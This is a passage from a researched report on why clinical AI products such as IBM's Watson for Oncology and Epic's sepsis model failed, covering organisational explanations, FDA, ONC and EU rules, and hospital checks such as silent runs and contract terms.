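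Her other idea, structural secrecy, concerns how organisations divide up information, and it doesn't require anyone to hide anything. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary by the US agency for healthcare quality, describes knowledge scattered among separate groups. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* stresses that the engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, did speak up. The relevant facts still never came together in one place.

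Structural secrecy fits the case of Epic's model better than any other theory. By 2019 UCHealth had measured late alerts, staff at several other health systems were complaining about missed cases, and ward nurses knew how often the alarm was wrong. Each had part of the evidence, but it was no one's job to put it together, and no one did until Michigan's researchers and STAT in 2021. The theory also fits MD Anderson, where one plan was to build Watson on the patient record system and another was to replace that system, and nobody connected the two.

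Structural secrecy is a poor explanation for Watson for Oncology, because Norden's slides showed the managers the evidence in one place. At NaviHealth, the senior manager who said the company was unaware of the 2021 complaints was in effect offering this explanation. That could be true, but it can also be convenient for an organisation when bad news stops with the supervisors.

The best evidence of normalisation is again at MD Anderson, where 12 contract extensions and repeated payments without proof of delivery suggest that staff had stopped seeing the rules as binding. Nurses who learn to dismiss high sepsis scores have also normalised a warning, though this is sensible if those scores are wrong seven times in eight. Norden wrote "unsafe and incorrect", so his colleagues had plainly not come to see Watson's errors as normal.

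Barry Staw offered a different explanation in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He had business students play an executive who gives research money to one of two company divisions, learns how it performed, and then allocates more. Students gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Staw argued that they were trying to justify the first decision, and psychologists now call this escalation of commitment.

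If Staw's escalation explains what happened at MD Anderson, spending should have grown after bad news and stopped once the original decision-maker was gone. The timing partly fits, since Lynda Chin left in April 2015 and IBM's support ended 17 months later. But the Regents had received good news, including "positive" live tests, and spending more on a project that seems to be working is not escalation in Staw's sense. The switch to Epic's records is also a simpler explanation for the stop.

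The same distinction matters for IBM. Vuori writes that the company escalated its commitment in response to successful laboratory results, and that managers then expected more than they could deliver, which describes overconfidence after success. Staw's theory applies better to the year after Norden's slides, when IBM kept selling and almost doubled its patient count. But IBM also issued 11 software releases in that time, and a company that believed it could fix the faults would have behaved in much the same way. Without minutes of what managers said, nobody can tell whether IBM continued out of self-justification or because it reasonably thought it could fix the faults.

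In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken looked at people who never speak up. They argue that managers who dislike criticism and assume they know best build an organisation with few channels for bad news. Employees conclude that speaking up is useless or risky, and managers mistake their silence for agreement. The paper is theoretical and does not test the idea on a company.

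Chin's defence closely matches the last step, because she told the auditors that the IT leaders had agreed with her by not objecting. At IBM, developers and oncologists confided to Norden that the product was very limited, which suggests they did not feel able to say so more widely. But many others in these cases spoke up. The doctor at Jupiter swore at IBM's executives, NaviHealth's clinicians complained in writing, and UCHealth's nurses answered frankly as soon as somebody asked.

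This comparison is biased against Morrison and Milliken, though. Reporters and auditors find the cases where somebody left a slide, a message or a complaint. If everyone at a company had doubts and kept them private, there would be no documents to leak and the product would not appear in this history.

### Ignorance and honest disagreement

A much simpler explanation is that most people did not know the products were poor, and those who had seen evidence disagreed about what it meant. This explains a great deal about the case of Epic's sepsis model. Singh asked people on Twitter not to "dunk" on Epic, and attributed the discrepancy to Epic's use of billing codes. Even the Epic employee who helped write the 2019 UCHealth study could reasonably have seen its results as good news, despite the late alerts, because the model beat the hospitals' existing score.

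Doctors could also disagree about Watson in good faith. Those in New York and Denmark trusted different studies, and neither group was careless in calling the other's choices wrong.

Ignorance cannot explain why people failed to act after the evidence was available. The IBM managers who had seen Norden's slides could have corrected John Kelly when he misdescribed Watson's training data the following year. Hospitals have had less excuse since Michigan published its results in June 2021, yet more than 100 organisations were still running Epic's first version four years later. Some may have tested it and found it useful, while others may lack the staff to train the new version on their own patients, as Epic now advises.

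People can also stay ignorant on purpose. A vendor that avoids a trial because the result might be embarrassing can later say truthfully that it had no evidence of a problem. Norden's warning about a rigorous study is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that IBM avoided one for that reason.

### Which kind of failure each case was

An internal evaluation can fail in five ways: a missing test, withheld results, sales claims that contradict the results, a bypassed approval process or an overruled finding. Most of the cases fit at least one of these, but the strength of the evidence varies greatly.

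| Case | Best-supported failure | Does a document show someone overruling an internal finding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watson for Oncology | Sales claims contradicted internal findings; no clinical trial | Not quite: managers received the warning and sales continued, but no record of their decision is public |
| MD Anderson's Advisor | Bypassed approval | No; the auditors found no internal warning about the software |
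| Epic's sepsis model, version 1 | Many hospitals used it without a local test | No |
| nH Predict | No published test of accuracy | For individual patients, yes: staff messages describe a company doctor overturning their advice. For the algorithm, no |
| TruDi | Overruled warning, alleged in a lawsuit | No; the supporting material is under seal |
| Babylon's chatbot | Claims went beyond a weak test | No; former and current staff told Forbes of concerns |
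| Pieces | Unclear, because the company's test results are not public | No |

Watson for Oncology comes closest to the familiar story of executives carrying on despite experts' warnings. But the managers may have expected planned updates to fix the faults. If so, they should be judged differently from managers who simply put sales first.

No document or named witness shows that Epic overruled an internal finding against its sepsis model. Staff at several hospitals raised doubts, but STAT's reporting does not establish how their managers responded. The classification would change if a dated internal test showed that the model's accuracy collapsed once Epic removed the scores produced after treatment began, and Epic had kept giving customers the old figures.

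## What did the law require, and what does it require now?

Neither IBM nor Epic put its product through review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before hospitals used it on patients. The FDA regulates medical devices, and the legal definition of a device can include software that helps diagnose or treat disease. But the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016, excluded some clinical decision support software from that definition, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. A company whose software is excluded does not need clearance or have to show the agency any evidence.

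The exemption largely confirmed existing practice. In a 2014 report with two other agencies, the FDA had proposed not to regulate most clinical decision support, even products that met the definition of a device. STAT reported in 2017 that IBM had lobbied Congress to exempt software like Watson from FDA regulation.

### The four conditions

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and a summary by the training provider CITI Program describe four conditions for the exemption. Software must meet all of them:

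1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, in the statute's words, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes this condition in full.

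These conditions cover the software's purpose and how it presents its advice, but not its accuracy. A company decides for itself whether its software meets them, without applying to the FDA, so the agency may never look at a product that its maker has misclassified.

| Condition | Watson for Oncology | Epic's sepsis model, version 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No images or signals | Probably met: a nurse typed in the case, or the software took it from the record | Arguable: the model used recorded values, but some came from monitors and it rescored patients every 15 minutes |
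| Medical information | Met | Met |
| Supports a professional's decision | Met: doctors saw a list of treatments | Arguable: staff saw a risk score and an alarm, with no recommended treatment |
| Professional can review the basis | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Watson displayed studies beside each treatment, and IBM could argue that an oncologist who read them had enough to judge the advice. But the advice did not come from those studies, so a surgeon such as Taewoo Kang could see that a study did not fit the patient but not why Watson had recommended the drug. Watson probably qualified if "the basis" means evidence relevant to the treatment, but probably not if it means the source of the recommendation.

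Epic's model has a weaker claim, because its workings were unpublished and a nurse responding to a sepsis alarm has little time to check the reasoning anyway. The FDA does not appear to have ruled publicly on either product.

### Six years without a final interpretation

The FDA published a draft interpretation of the exemption in December 2017, a second draft in September 2019 and the final version in September 2022. Drafts are not binding, so for nearly six years companies had only the wording of the Act and the agency's provisional views. IBM sold Watson for Oncology for most of that time, and hundreds of hospitals started using Epic's first model.

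The 2022 guidance was much stricter than many companies wanted. Under it, software that gives a risk score or the probability of a condition counts as a device, according to MedTech Dive. The guidance included software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example. Epic released version 2 of its model about two months later. The FDA did not authorise any AI tool for sepsis until April 2024, so hospitals ran version 2 for well over a year without the review that the agency's guidance called for.

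Guidance sets out the FDA's view of the law, but the agency still has to decide whether to act against a particular product. Acting against Epic would have meant telling hundreds of hospitals to turn off an alarm for a disease that kills quickly, when no authorised product could replace it. That may be why the FDA held back, but its inaction also meant that companies could ignore the guidance with few consequences.

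McCarty (2026) wrote in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* that the guidance had "set a dismal record for pushback". Covington reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, accused the FDA of adding conditions Congress had not written. They had a point, because the Act does not mention risk scores. But it also requires that a professional be able to review the basis for the advice, and a number alone gives them nothing to review.

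On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced the guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not seek public comment first, which they call unusual for changes of this size. They quote FDA commissioner Marty Makary as saying the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The new version is looser in at least two ways. The FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). It will also use its discretion not to enforce the device rules against certain prediction software, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*.

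A sepsis alarm probably still counts as a device. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists "time-critical use" among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight, along with marketing claims suggesting it makes clinical decisions. A product like Watson, which offers a doctor several treatments for decisions that aren't urgent, would now have a better chance of avoiding review than in 2022.

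### What the FDA required of a sepsis tool

The FDA authorised the first AI tool for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, on April 2, 2024. Its maker, the Chicago company Prenosis, had applied 11 months earlier through the "De Novo" route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices.

Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces the agency's summary of its decision, reports that Prenosis trained the model on 2,366 patients at three sites and tested it on 746 patients at three independent hospitals. The AUROC was 0.81 or 0.84, depending on how the researchers combined three doctors' judgments of who had sepsis. The model narrowly passed its target of 0.75, since the 95% confidence interval around the lower result ran from 0.76 to 0.86.

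Epic's own AUROC for its first model would also have beaten this target, but Michigan's would have missed it. An FDA review of Epic's model would have depended largely on which definition of sepsis the agency accepted. In its order to Prenosis, the FDA (2024) required the maker of any such tool to give a clinical justification for how it decides which patients really had the disease, and billing codes would have been hard to defend under that rule.

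The order applies to every later product of the same type. The maker must test the software on data it did not use for training, from patients representative of those it will serve, and must report results separately for each site and for relevant demographic groups. The label must describe situations where the software may perform badly. After the sale, the maker must keep checking performance in real use and have a procedure for telling users how well the software currently works. No such duty covered Epic's first model during the years it spread.

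The ImmunoScore has a narrower use than Epic's alert. Clinicians order it, like a laboratory test, for a patient they already suspect of having sepsis and for whom they have ordered a blood culture. According to the FDA's summary, it is not for continuous monitoring, and Prenosis had not validated it for intensive care. It also needs results from two blood tests, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, that the study hospitals did not routinely run. For the study, a laboratory measured both in frozen samples. Because clinicians order the tool only when they already suspect sepsis, it cannot prompt that suspicion, and its AUROC is not directly comparable with that of an alert that runs on every patient.

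The evidence also did not show that the tool benefited patients. In their published study, *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues found that higher scores were associated with longer hospital stays and more ventilator use. They concluded that the tool could improve outcomes. A trial that assigned patients to care with or without the score could have tested this, but the FDA did not ask for one.

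### The disclosure rule and its repeal

Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), tried to make vendors disclose more. ONC is part of the US health department and certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programmes. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

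ONC published its HTI-1 rule in the Federal Register on January 9, 2024. From January 2025, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software had to give users a list of 31 facts about it, often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer had validated it and how well it performed. The vendor also had to manage the tool's risks.

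The HTI-1 rule covered Epic's sepsis model because Epic supplies it as part of its own certified health record software. Watson for Oncology would generally have fallen outside the rule because IBM sold it separately. Even for Epic's model, the rule set no minimum accuracy and did not require external validation. A developer with no external validation could mark that part of the model's information card as unavailable.

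A card for version 1 would still have been useful. If it had properly described the training data, a hospital data scientist could have asked early on why Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis.

In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the model cards. ONC cited a "lack of demonstrated clinical utility" and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, removes 14 and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC backed away from many of its other proposed cuts but still abolished the model cards.

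*Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from Congress's audit office (GAO), gives the rule's main effective date as December 28, 2026. As of December 5, vendors still formally have to provide the cards and manage the risks, but both duties end in 23 days.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. That is probably true, since a nurse on a night shift has no use for a list of the hospitals that supplied training data. But most people who commented on the proposal opposed the repeal, and some told ONC that the hospital teams that buy and oversee software were the ones reading the cards. The California Attorney General (2026) wrote to ONC in February that transparency was "the building block for accountability". The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed the final rule in general terms but said it was still evaluating it.

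The health department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. This figure includes all future savings, discounted at 7% a year. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the annual equivalent as $108.1 million. Only part of the savings can come from dropping the model cards.

ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. This is its weakest reason. The FDA had loosened its policy nine months earlier and had never reviewed many of the prediction tools inside health records. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by these tools on grounds such as race, sex or age, so a sepsis alert that missed two-thirds of cases in every group could comply with it.

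### Fraud, consumer protection and whistleblowers

Other laws apply once a product is on sale. The Justice Department used the Anti-Kickback Statute and the False Claims Act in its cases against eClinicalWorks and other health-record software vendors. The False Claims Act punishes those who cheat the government out of money, and selling a hospital an inaccurate model does not necessarily do that. The department could use the act against eClinicalWorks because doctors had claimed federal subsidies that depended on the software's certification, which the company had allegedly cheated to get.

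HTI-1 may have opened a similar route to liability for prediction models. A vendor that knowingly put a false accuracy figure on a model card to keep its certification might have caused its customers to make false claims to Medicare. Once HTI-5 takes effect, certification will no longer depend on the card. IBM was further from this kind of liability, since hospitals generally paid for Watson for Oncology themselves and IBM did not need ONC certification to sell it.

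State attorneys general have more freedom because state laws against deceptive trade practices require only a misleading claim, not a federal payment or a medical device. The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces and reached a settlement over the error rate the company advertised. In 2017, an attorney general could have asked whether IBM misled hospitals by stating that Watson drew on "thousands of historical cases". Such an inquiry requires someone to notice that the claim does not match the facts, and at IBM most of the people who knew this were employees.

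The False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a reason to come forward. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. Brendan Delaney, a software technician for New York City, started the eClinicalWorks case this way and received about $30 million. The Act also forbids employers from punishing staff for trying to stop fraud against the government.

This Act may not protect a doctor who warns that a vendor's software gives dangerous advice, as Andrew Norden did at IBM, because bad advice is not necessarily fraud. Employees of publicly traded companies have separate protection if they report that their employer is misleading shareholders. That would have covered some complaints at IBM but not at Epic, which is a private company. Some states, including California, protect hospital staff who report unsafe care. A person with doubts about a model would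 need a lawyer to work out which of these laws applied, and none of them requires a manager to act on the warning.

The government can also check vendors when it is their customer. Medicare is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states, and in the first three months it sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinician review, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests the software had not. According to Nonalgorithmic, the public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

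### Guidance from the hospitals' accreditor

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. The guidance advises hospitals to set up a formal process for overseeing AI, check tools for risks and bias, monitor them after installation and train the staff who use them. It also encourages hospitals to report safety problems confidentially so others can learn from them. Such reporting might have brought together the complaints that several hospitals separately had about Epic's model by 2019.

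The Joint Commission's guidance is voluntary. A hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation, and it does not bind vendors. It could still become influential, because hospitals tend to take the Commission's advice seriously and a patient's lawyer might ask why a hospital had not followed it. But a small hospital without a data scientist cannot do much local testing, even with good advice.

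| US rule or guidance, December 2026 | A treatment recommender like Watson | A sepsis alert inside the health record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA review before sale | Probably not required if doctors can review the basis for the advice | Probably required, but hospitals have used unreviewed alerts for years |
| Model card (until December 28) | Only if a record vendor supplies the tool as part of certified software | Required |
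| Discrimination rule | Applies to the hospital | Applies to the hospital |
| Joint Commission guidance | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### The European rules

European law has no comparable exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, in force since May 2021, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device. If a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, the class is higher. An independent body must assess the maker's evidence before a device in any of these classes can be sold. Watson for Oncology and Epic's model would both need this assessment.

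The rules were much weaker when IBM was selling Watson. Under the older directive, most stand-alone software fell into the lowest class, and makers could certify it themselves. Some products that entered the market that way can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their makers do not change them significantly and meet certain other conditions.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for makers of medical AI that needs an independent assessment. They must manage the quality of their training data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and declare the system's accuracy. For medical devices, these duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year, and in December it proposed regulating medical devices mainly under the device rules instead. European regulators, like American ones, have therefore come under pressure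 to require less of AI developers, although the European rules were much stricter to begin with.

### Is review worth the delay?

The case against reviewing every tool before sale is serious. If a sepsis alert works, more patients die with each month it is delayed. If Epic had needed clearance first, the MetroHealth trial, the best evidence that its alert helped patients, might have happened years later. To get clearance, Prenosis needed a bank of frozen blood samples, three test hospitals and an 11-month wait. A small company may run out of money during that process, though a large one can afford it.

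Review also works best for software that stays the same. The FDA authorised the ImmunoScore as a locked model, with fixed rules for turning inputs into a score. Hospitals can retrain Epic's second model on their own patients, so versions differ between hospitals and a single test could not cover them all. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes, which helps with a maker's own updates. It is less clear how this would work when dozens of hospitals each retrain the model.

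Disclosure is cheaper and faster, and it lets hospitals with different patients reach different decisions. But it protects patients only if somebody reads the figures, understands them and has the authority to reject the model. Hospitals kept using Epic's model after a trade magazine reported its high false-alarm rate in 2019. Accurate disclosures can also mislead, as Epic's AUROC could.

The law could require testing without requiring full FDA review of every tool. An independent test on a few hundred patients, with an agreed definition of the disease, would cost far less than a randomised trial and would have raised doubts about Epic's first model. A tool that sorts appointment requests could reasonably need less testing.

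Uneven enforcement also threatens small companies more than the argument about cost implies. Prenosis spent the time and money to get its sepsis tool authorised, then had to sell it to hospitals that could switch on Epic's unreviewed model for free.

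## Which checks would have caught these failures earlier?

Any hospital running Epic's sepsis model could have tested it as Michigan's researchers did. A hospital of Michigan's size could have collected enough data in about two weeks, before any nurse saw an alert. The same test would not have caught the failures at MD Anderson, which were in purchasing. A hospital therefore needs checks before it signs a contract, before it switches the software on, and for as long as the software runs.

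### Questions for the vendor

Three checks would have exposed the main weakness of Epic's first model: what outcome it learned to predict, when that outcome counted as having started, and which inputs recorded something a clinician had already done. The model learned to predict billing codes, the outcome counted as having started when clinicians intervened, and the inputs included antibiotic orders. A data scientist at UCHealth who saw these facts together in 2017 could have predicted that many alerts would come after a doctor had acted. UCHealth's own test found late alerts in 2019.

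A buyer of Watson for Oncology in February 2017 could have asked how many patients it had trained on for each cancer, and how many of them were real. An honest answer would have been a few hundred cases, mostly or entirely invented. An insurer that asked about nH Predict would have learned that its predictions are based on how long past patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay.

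A vendor can answer easily, since it already has the facts. But the federal rule that requires record vendors to supply them ends on December 28, 2026. A vendor can also give a false answer, as IBM did about Watson's training cases. A hospital can guard against both problems by writing the answers into the contract, with a right to cancel and recover its money if one is untrue. Disclosure would not have helped MD Anderson, which was developing the Advisor with IBM and could see how it worked.

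### Tests by outsiders

Epic's model had been running at UCHealth for 20 months before the first test of it there was published. Epic could have paid independent researchers to test the model at a few hospitals before release. If they had used a definition of sepsis like Michigan's, they would probably have got a similarly poor result.

Before first selling Watson, IBM could have tested it the way the Bangkok researchers later did, which takes only past cases and a panel of oncologists. The Bangkok panel found 24% of Watson's options unacceptable. At that rate, a panel reviewing 20 cases would have had a more than 99% chance of finding at least one unacceptable option. But the panel also rejected 15% of the doctors' own choices, so a few bad recommendations would not have shown that Watson was worse than the doctors. A panel needs roughly 300 cases to reliably detect a difference between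 24% and 15%.

Outside tests are most useful when they compare rival products on the same patients. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* describes a Yale study that found huge differences in performance among six early warning systems. The analysis took a supercomputer several days, so few hospitals could repeat it.

An outside test can miss problems that depend on the buyer. Even a perfectly accurate length-of-stay forecast would have become harmful once NaviHealth's managers treated it as a target. The alert thresholds that Wong and colleagues needed for Epic's second model also differed so much between health systems that a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could have had far too many alerts or far too few.

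### A two-week silent run

The length of a silent run depends on how precisely the hospital wants to measure accuracy. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which is the typical size of the error due to chance:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)}

Here A is the true AUROC, m is the number of patients with sepsis and n is the number without. Q₁ is the chance that two random patients with sepsis both score higher than one random patient without it. Q₂ is the chance that one random patient with sepsis scores higher than two random patients without it. A common approximation is Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

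The patient numbers and the true AUROC of 0.63 come from the 2021 Michigan study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

1. Michigan had 38,455 hospitalisations in 318 days, or 121 a day. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of them, or about eight a day. Collecting 100 cases would therefore take about 12.5 days, and the hospital would also collect about 1,407 hospitalisations without sepsis.
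2. Q₁ = 0.63/1.37 = 0.460, and Q₂ = 0.794/1.63 = 0.487. A² is 0.397.
3. The top of the fraction is 0.233 + (99 × 0.063) + (1,406 × 0.090), or about 133.
4. Dividing by 100 × 1,407 gives 0.00095, and the square root is 0.031.
5. The 95% range is 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.63, or 0.57 to 0.69.

Epic's lowest advertised figure, 0.76, is more than four standard errors away, so chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 patients with sepsis, so adding thousands more patients without sepsis would barely reduce it.

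From the same two weeks, the hospital could have obtained figures that matter more to a ward. At Michigan's threshold, the model would have flagged about 273 hospitalisations, of which 33 involved sepsis. Allowing for chance, the hospital could have concluded that the model caught between 24% and 42% of cases and that between 8% and 16% of flagged patients had sepsis. It would have needed a few more weeks for the last patients to go home and for staff to check the records.

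One hundred cases are enough to reject 0.76, but some checks need more. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) describes 100 patients with the condition and 100 without it as a starting point, and cites a minimum of 200 of each for checking whether predicted risks match the true risks. The paper reports 100 simulated studies of a covid-19 model whose predictions were exactly right. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated true risk ranged from zero to about 30%, purely by chance.

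### Which patients count as septic, and when

The two-week calculation assumes that the hospital grades the model sensibly. The table applies the same formula to results researchers got by grading Epic's first model in different ways. The first result comes from UCHealth and the rest from Michigan.

| How the hospital grades the scores | AUROC in the full study | Likely range from 100 cases | Comparison with Epic's 0.76 |
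| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing codes for sepsis | 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.79 | Consistent with it |
| Clinical criteria, all scores until discharge | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.92 | Better than advertised |
| Clinical criteria, only scores before onset | 0.63 | 0.57 to 0.69 | Clearly worse |
| Clinical criteria, only scores before onset and before any order for treatment or tests | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.53 | No better than chance |

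A hospital that used either of the first two methods would have switched the model on, believing the results justified it. A hospital should therefore write down, before the run starts, which patients count as septic and which scores count as early enough. Otherwise, somebody who wants the product can later choose the analysis that makes it look best. The plan should also say whether the hospital will evaluate each patient's highest score or every score, because the two methods gave Tuttle and colleagues very different results for Epic's second model.

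The label also needs checking. Two doctors could each read the records of the 100 patients labelled septic and of 100 chosen at random from the other 1,407. If two patients in the random sample turned out to have sepsis, the label would probably have missed sepsis in about 28 of the 1,407, though a sample that small gives only a rough estimate. At 15 minutes a record, this would take 100 hours of doctors' time.

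The hospital should also test the model against the maker's own definition, even if that definition is poor, because this helps locate the fault. If the model does well on billing codes and badly on clinical criteria, the software is probably working as its maker intended but predicting the wrong thing. If it does badly on both, something may be wrong with the installation.

Doctors and engineers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children encountered an installation fault of this kind in their own model, which read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which would need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of 0.90 on held-back images, which fell to 0.50 in the silent run. At the threshold the team had set, the model flagged all 523 kidney images as obstructed.

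The model did worse on the new images because many were PNG files, while the original images were JPEGs. The team had first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger and more often had the obstruction in the right kidney, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. Once the engineers saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85, and a retrained version scored 0.91 in a second silent run. If the hospital had gone straight to live use, doctors would have received a surgical warning about every infant because of a file format difference they were unlikely to notice.

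The silent run has to come before staff start using the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model silently side by side, but their hospitals already depended on them for patient care.

A silent run cannot show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the scores. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome linked to the one that matters. For sepsis, this could be the number of patients flagged before a doctor ordered antibiotics. A short run would also miss rare injuries like those reported with TruDi.

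### What to put in the contract

Better purchase terms would have helped MD Anderson most. The hospital could have recorded every change of goal and paid IBM and PwC only after someone other than the project's leader had accepted each piece of work against a written milestone. Payments to IBM could also have stopped automatically at the limit the Regents had approved, until the Regents voted again. Chin's main defence was that the project was an experiment whose goals changed, and these terms would have allowed for that.

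A contract should also guarantee the hospital's right to publish its test results and share them with other customers. That right might not have been enough in the case of Watson's Danish trial, which ended in a refusal that the hospital never wrote up. Nothing public shows that IBM prevented publication, and a hospital with a right to publish may not use it. A stronger term would require both sides to send the result of any local test to a shared register.

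Contract exit terms are easy to neglect while everyone is enthusiastic. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a government hospital in Southeast Asia that launched an information chatbot in December 2023 and dropped it in February 2025 because few people used it and it overlapped with other systems. The paper found no other direct evidence of this kind of administrative AI being permanently withdrawn, and it recommends that contracts settle in advance who exports the data, removes the software and pays for the transition.

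*Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) adds that a hospital should be able to replace one tool with another without rebuilding its workflows. It also recommends that buyers count any rights to patient data they give the vendor as part of the price.

Most of these terms would not have applied to Epic's free, built-in sepsis model, because a hospital had no payment to withhold and perhaps no new contract to negotiate. Hospitals can close this gap by requiring the same approval for switching on a free model as for buying one. Hospitals in the Honor Roll could also ask Epic to guarantee that they would keep their grant if they turned off a feature for safety reasons.

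### Who can switch it off

In the 2024 survey by Chang and colleagues, 66% of hospitals with predictive models had a special committee or task force responsible for evaluating them, and 55% made a senior executive accountable. About three-quarters named more than one responsible party, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check the same models.

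Several reviewers may notice more problems than one would, but when four parties are responsible, each can wait for the other three to act. The survey asked who evaluates the models, but not who can turn them off. Wang and Wang cite interviews with 21 experts who described a "responsibility vacuum" in monitoring and maintenance. They write that a dashboard can show a fault but doesn't give anyone the authority to fix it.

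A hospital could name one clinician, with a deputy for nights and holidays, who can suspend a model the same day without asking whoever bought it. This clinician would report to the board's quality committee, and anyone who wanted the model turned back on would have to give written reasons. At MD Anderson, the clinician would have needed to report to the Regents rather than the president, because the president's wife led the project.

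When UCHealth's researchers found the late alerts, by February 2019 at the latest, such a person there could have suspended Epic's model or decided in writing that it was still better than the old score. At other hospitals, staff could have brought such a person the complaints they later described to STAT. This would not have helped patients affected by nH Predict, because insurers and their contractors run that tool and nursing homes cannot turn it off.

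Giving clinicians the authority to stop a tool costs almost nothing, but it can do harm if a nervous clinician turns off a useful alert after one bad night. A suspension should therefore lapse after, say, two weeks unless the committee confirms it.

### After the software goes live

A model that works well at first can get worse even if no one changes it. Halamka and Cerrato describe an example in *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms*, on the Mayo Clinic Platform website. Reporters from STAT and researchers at MIT built a sepsis model from the records of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2010. Its AUROC fell from 0.73 at the start to below 0.60 by the end of 2015. Halamka and Cerrato attribute the drop to changes in the inputs, including the hospital's switch to a new set of diagnosis codes.

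A routine check at the University of Pennsylvania found a similar decline in a model used on real patients. The model prompts cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients who are likely to die soon, and its ability to predict deaths had worsened by 7 percentage points during the covid-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, told KFF Health News that the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt the conversation, and that some patients may have had unnecessary chemotherapy as a result.

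Regular monitoring can also catch problems quickly. UW Health in Wisconsin uses software that drafts notes from doctors' conversations with patients. After a template change, the accuracy of the diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35%, according to Wang and Wang. Staff who reviewed the figures every week noticed the drop, redesigned the template and retrained users.

Staff needed to compare the scores from Epic's first model with what happened to patients. A large hospital that did this from June 2017 could have found that summer that the model performed poorly. Hospitals can easily set up monitoring that would miss such a case, because a check that only looks for changes in accuracy won't detect a model that was poor from the start.

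A gradual decline in a model's performance is harder to detect than poor performance at launch. Suppose a hospital compares two periods with 100 sepsis cases each, and the model's AUROC has really fallen by 0.07. The standard error of the difference is about 0.04, so the hospital could easily mistake the fall for chance variation. With 300 cases in each period, the fall would usually be distinguishable from chance.

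Incident reports can reveal problems that the statistics miss, provided they reach someone outside the hospital. Jupiter's doctor complained about Watson directly to IBM's executives in 2017, but this did not warn other customers.

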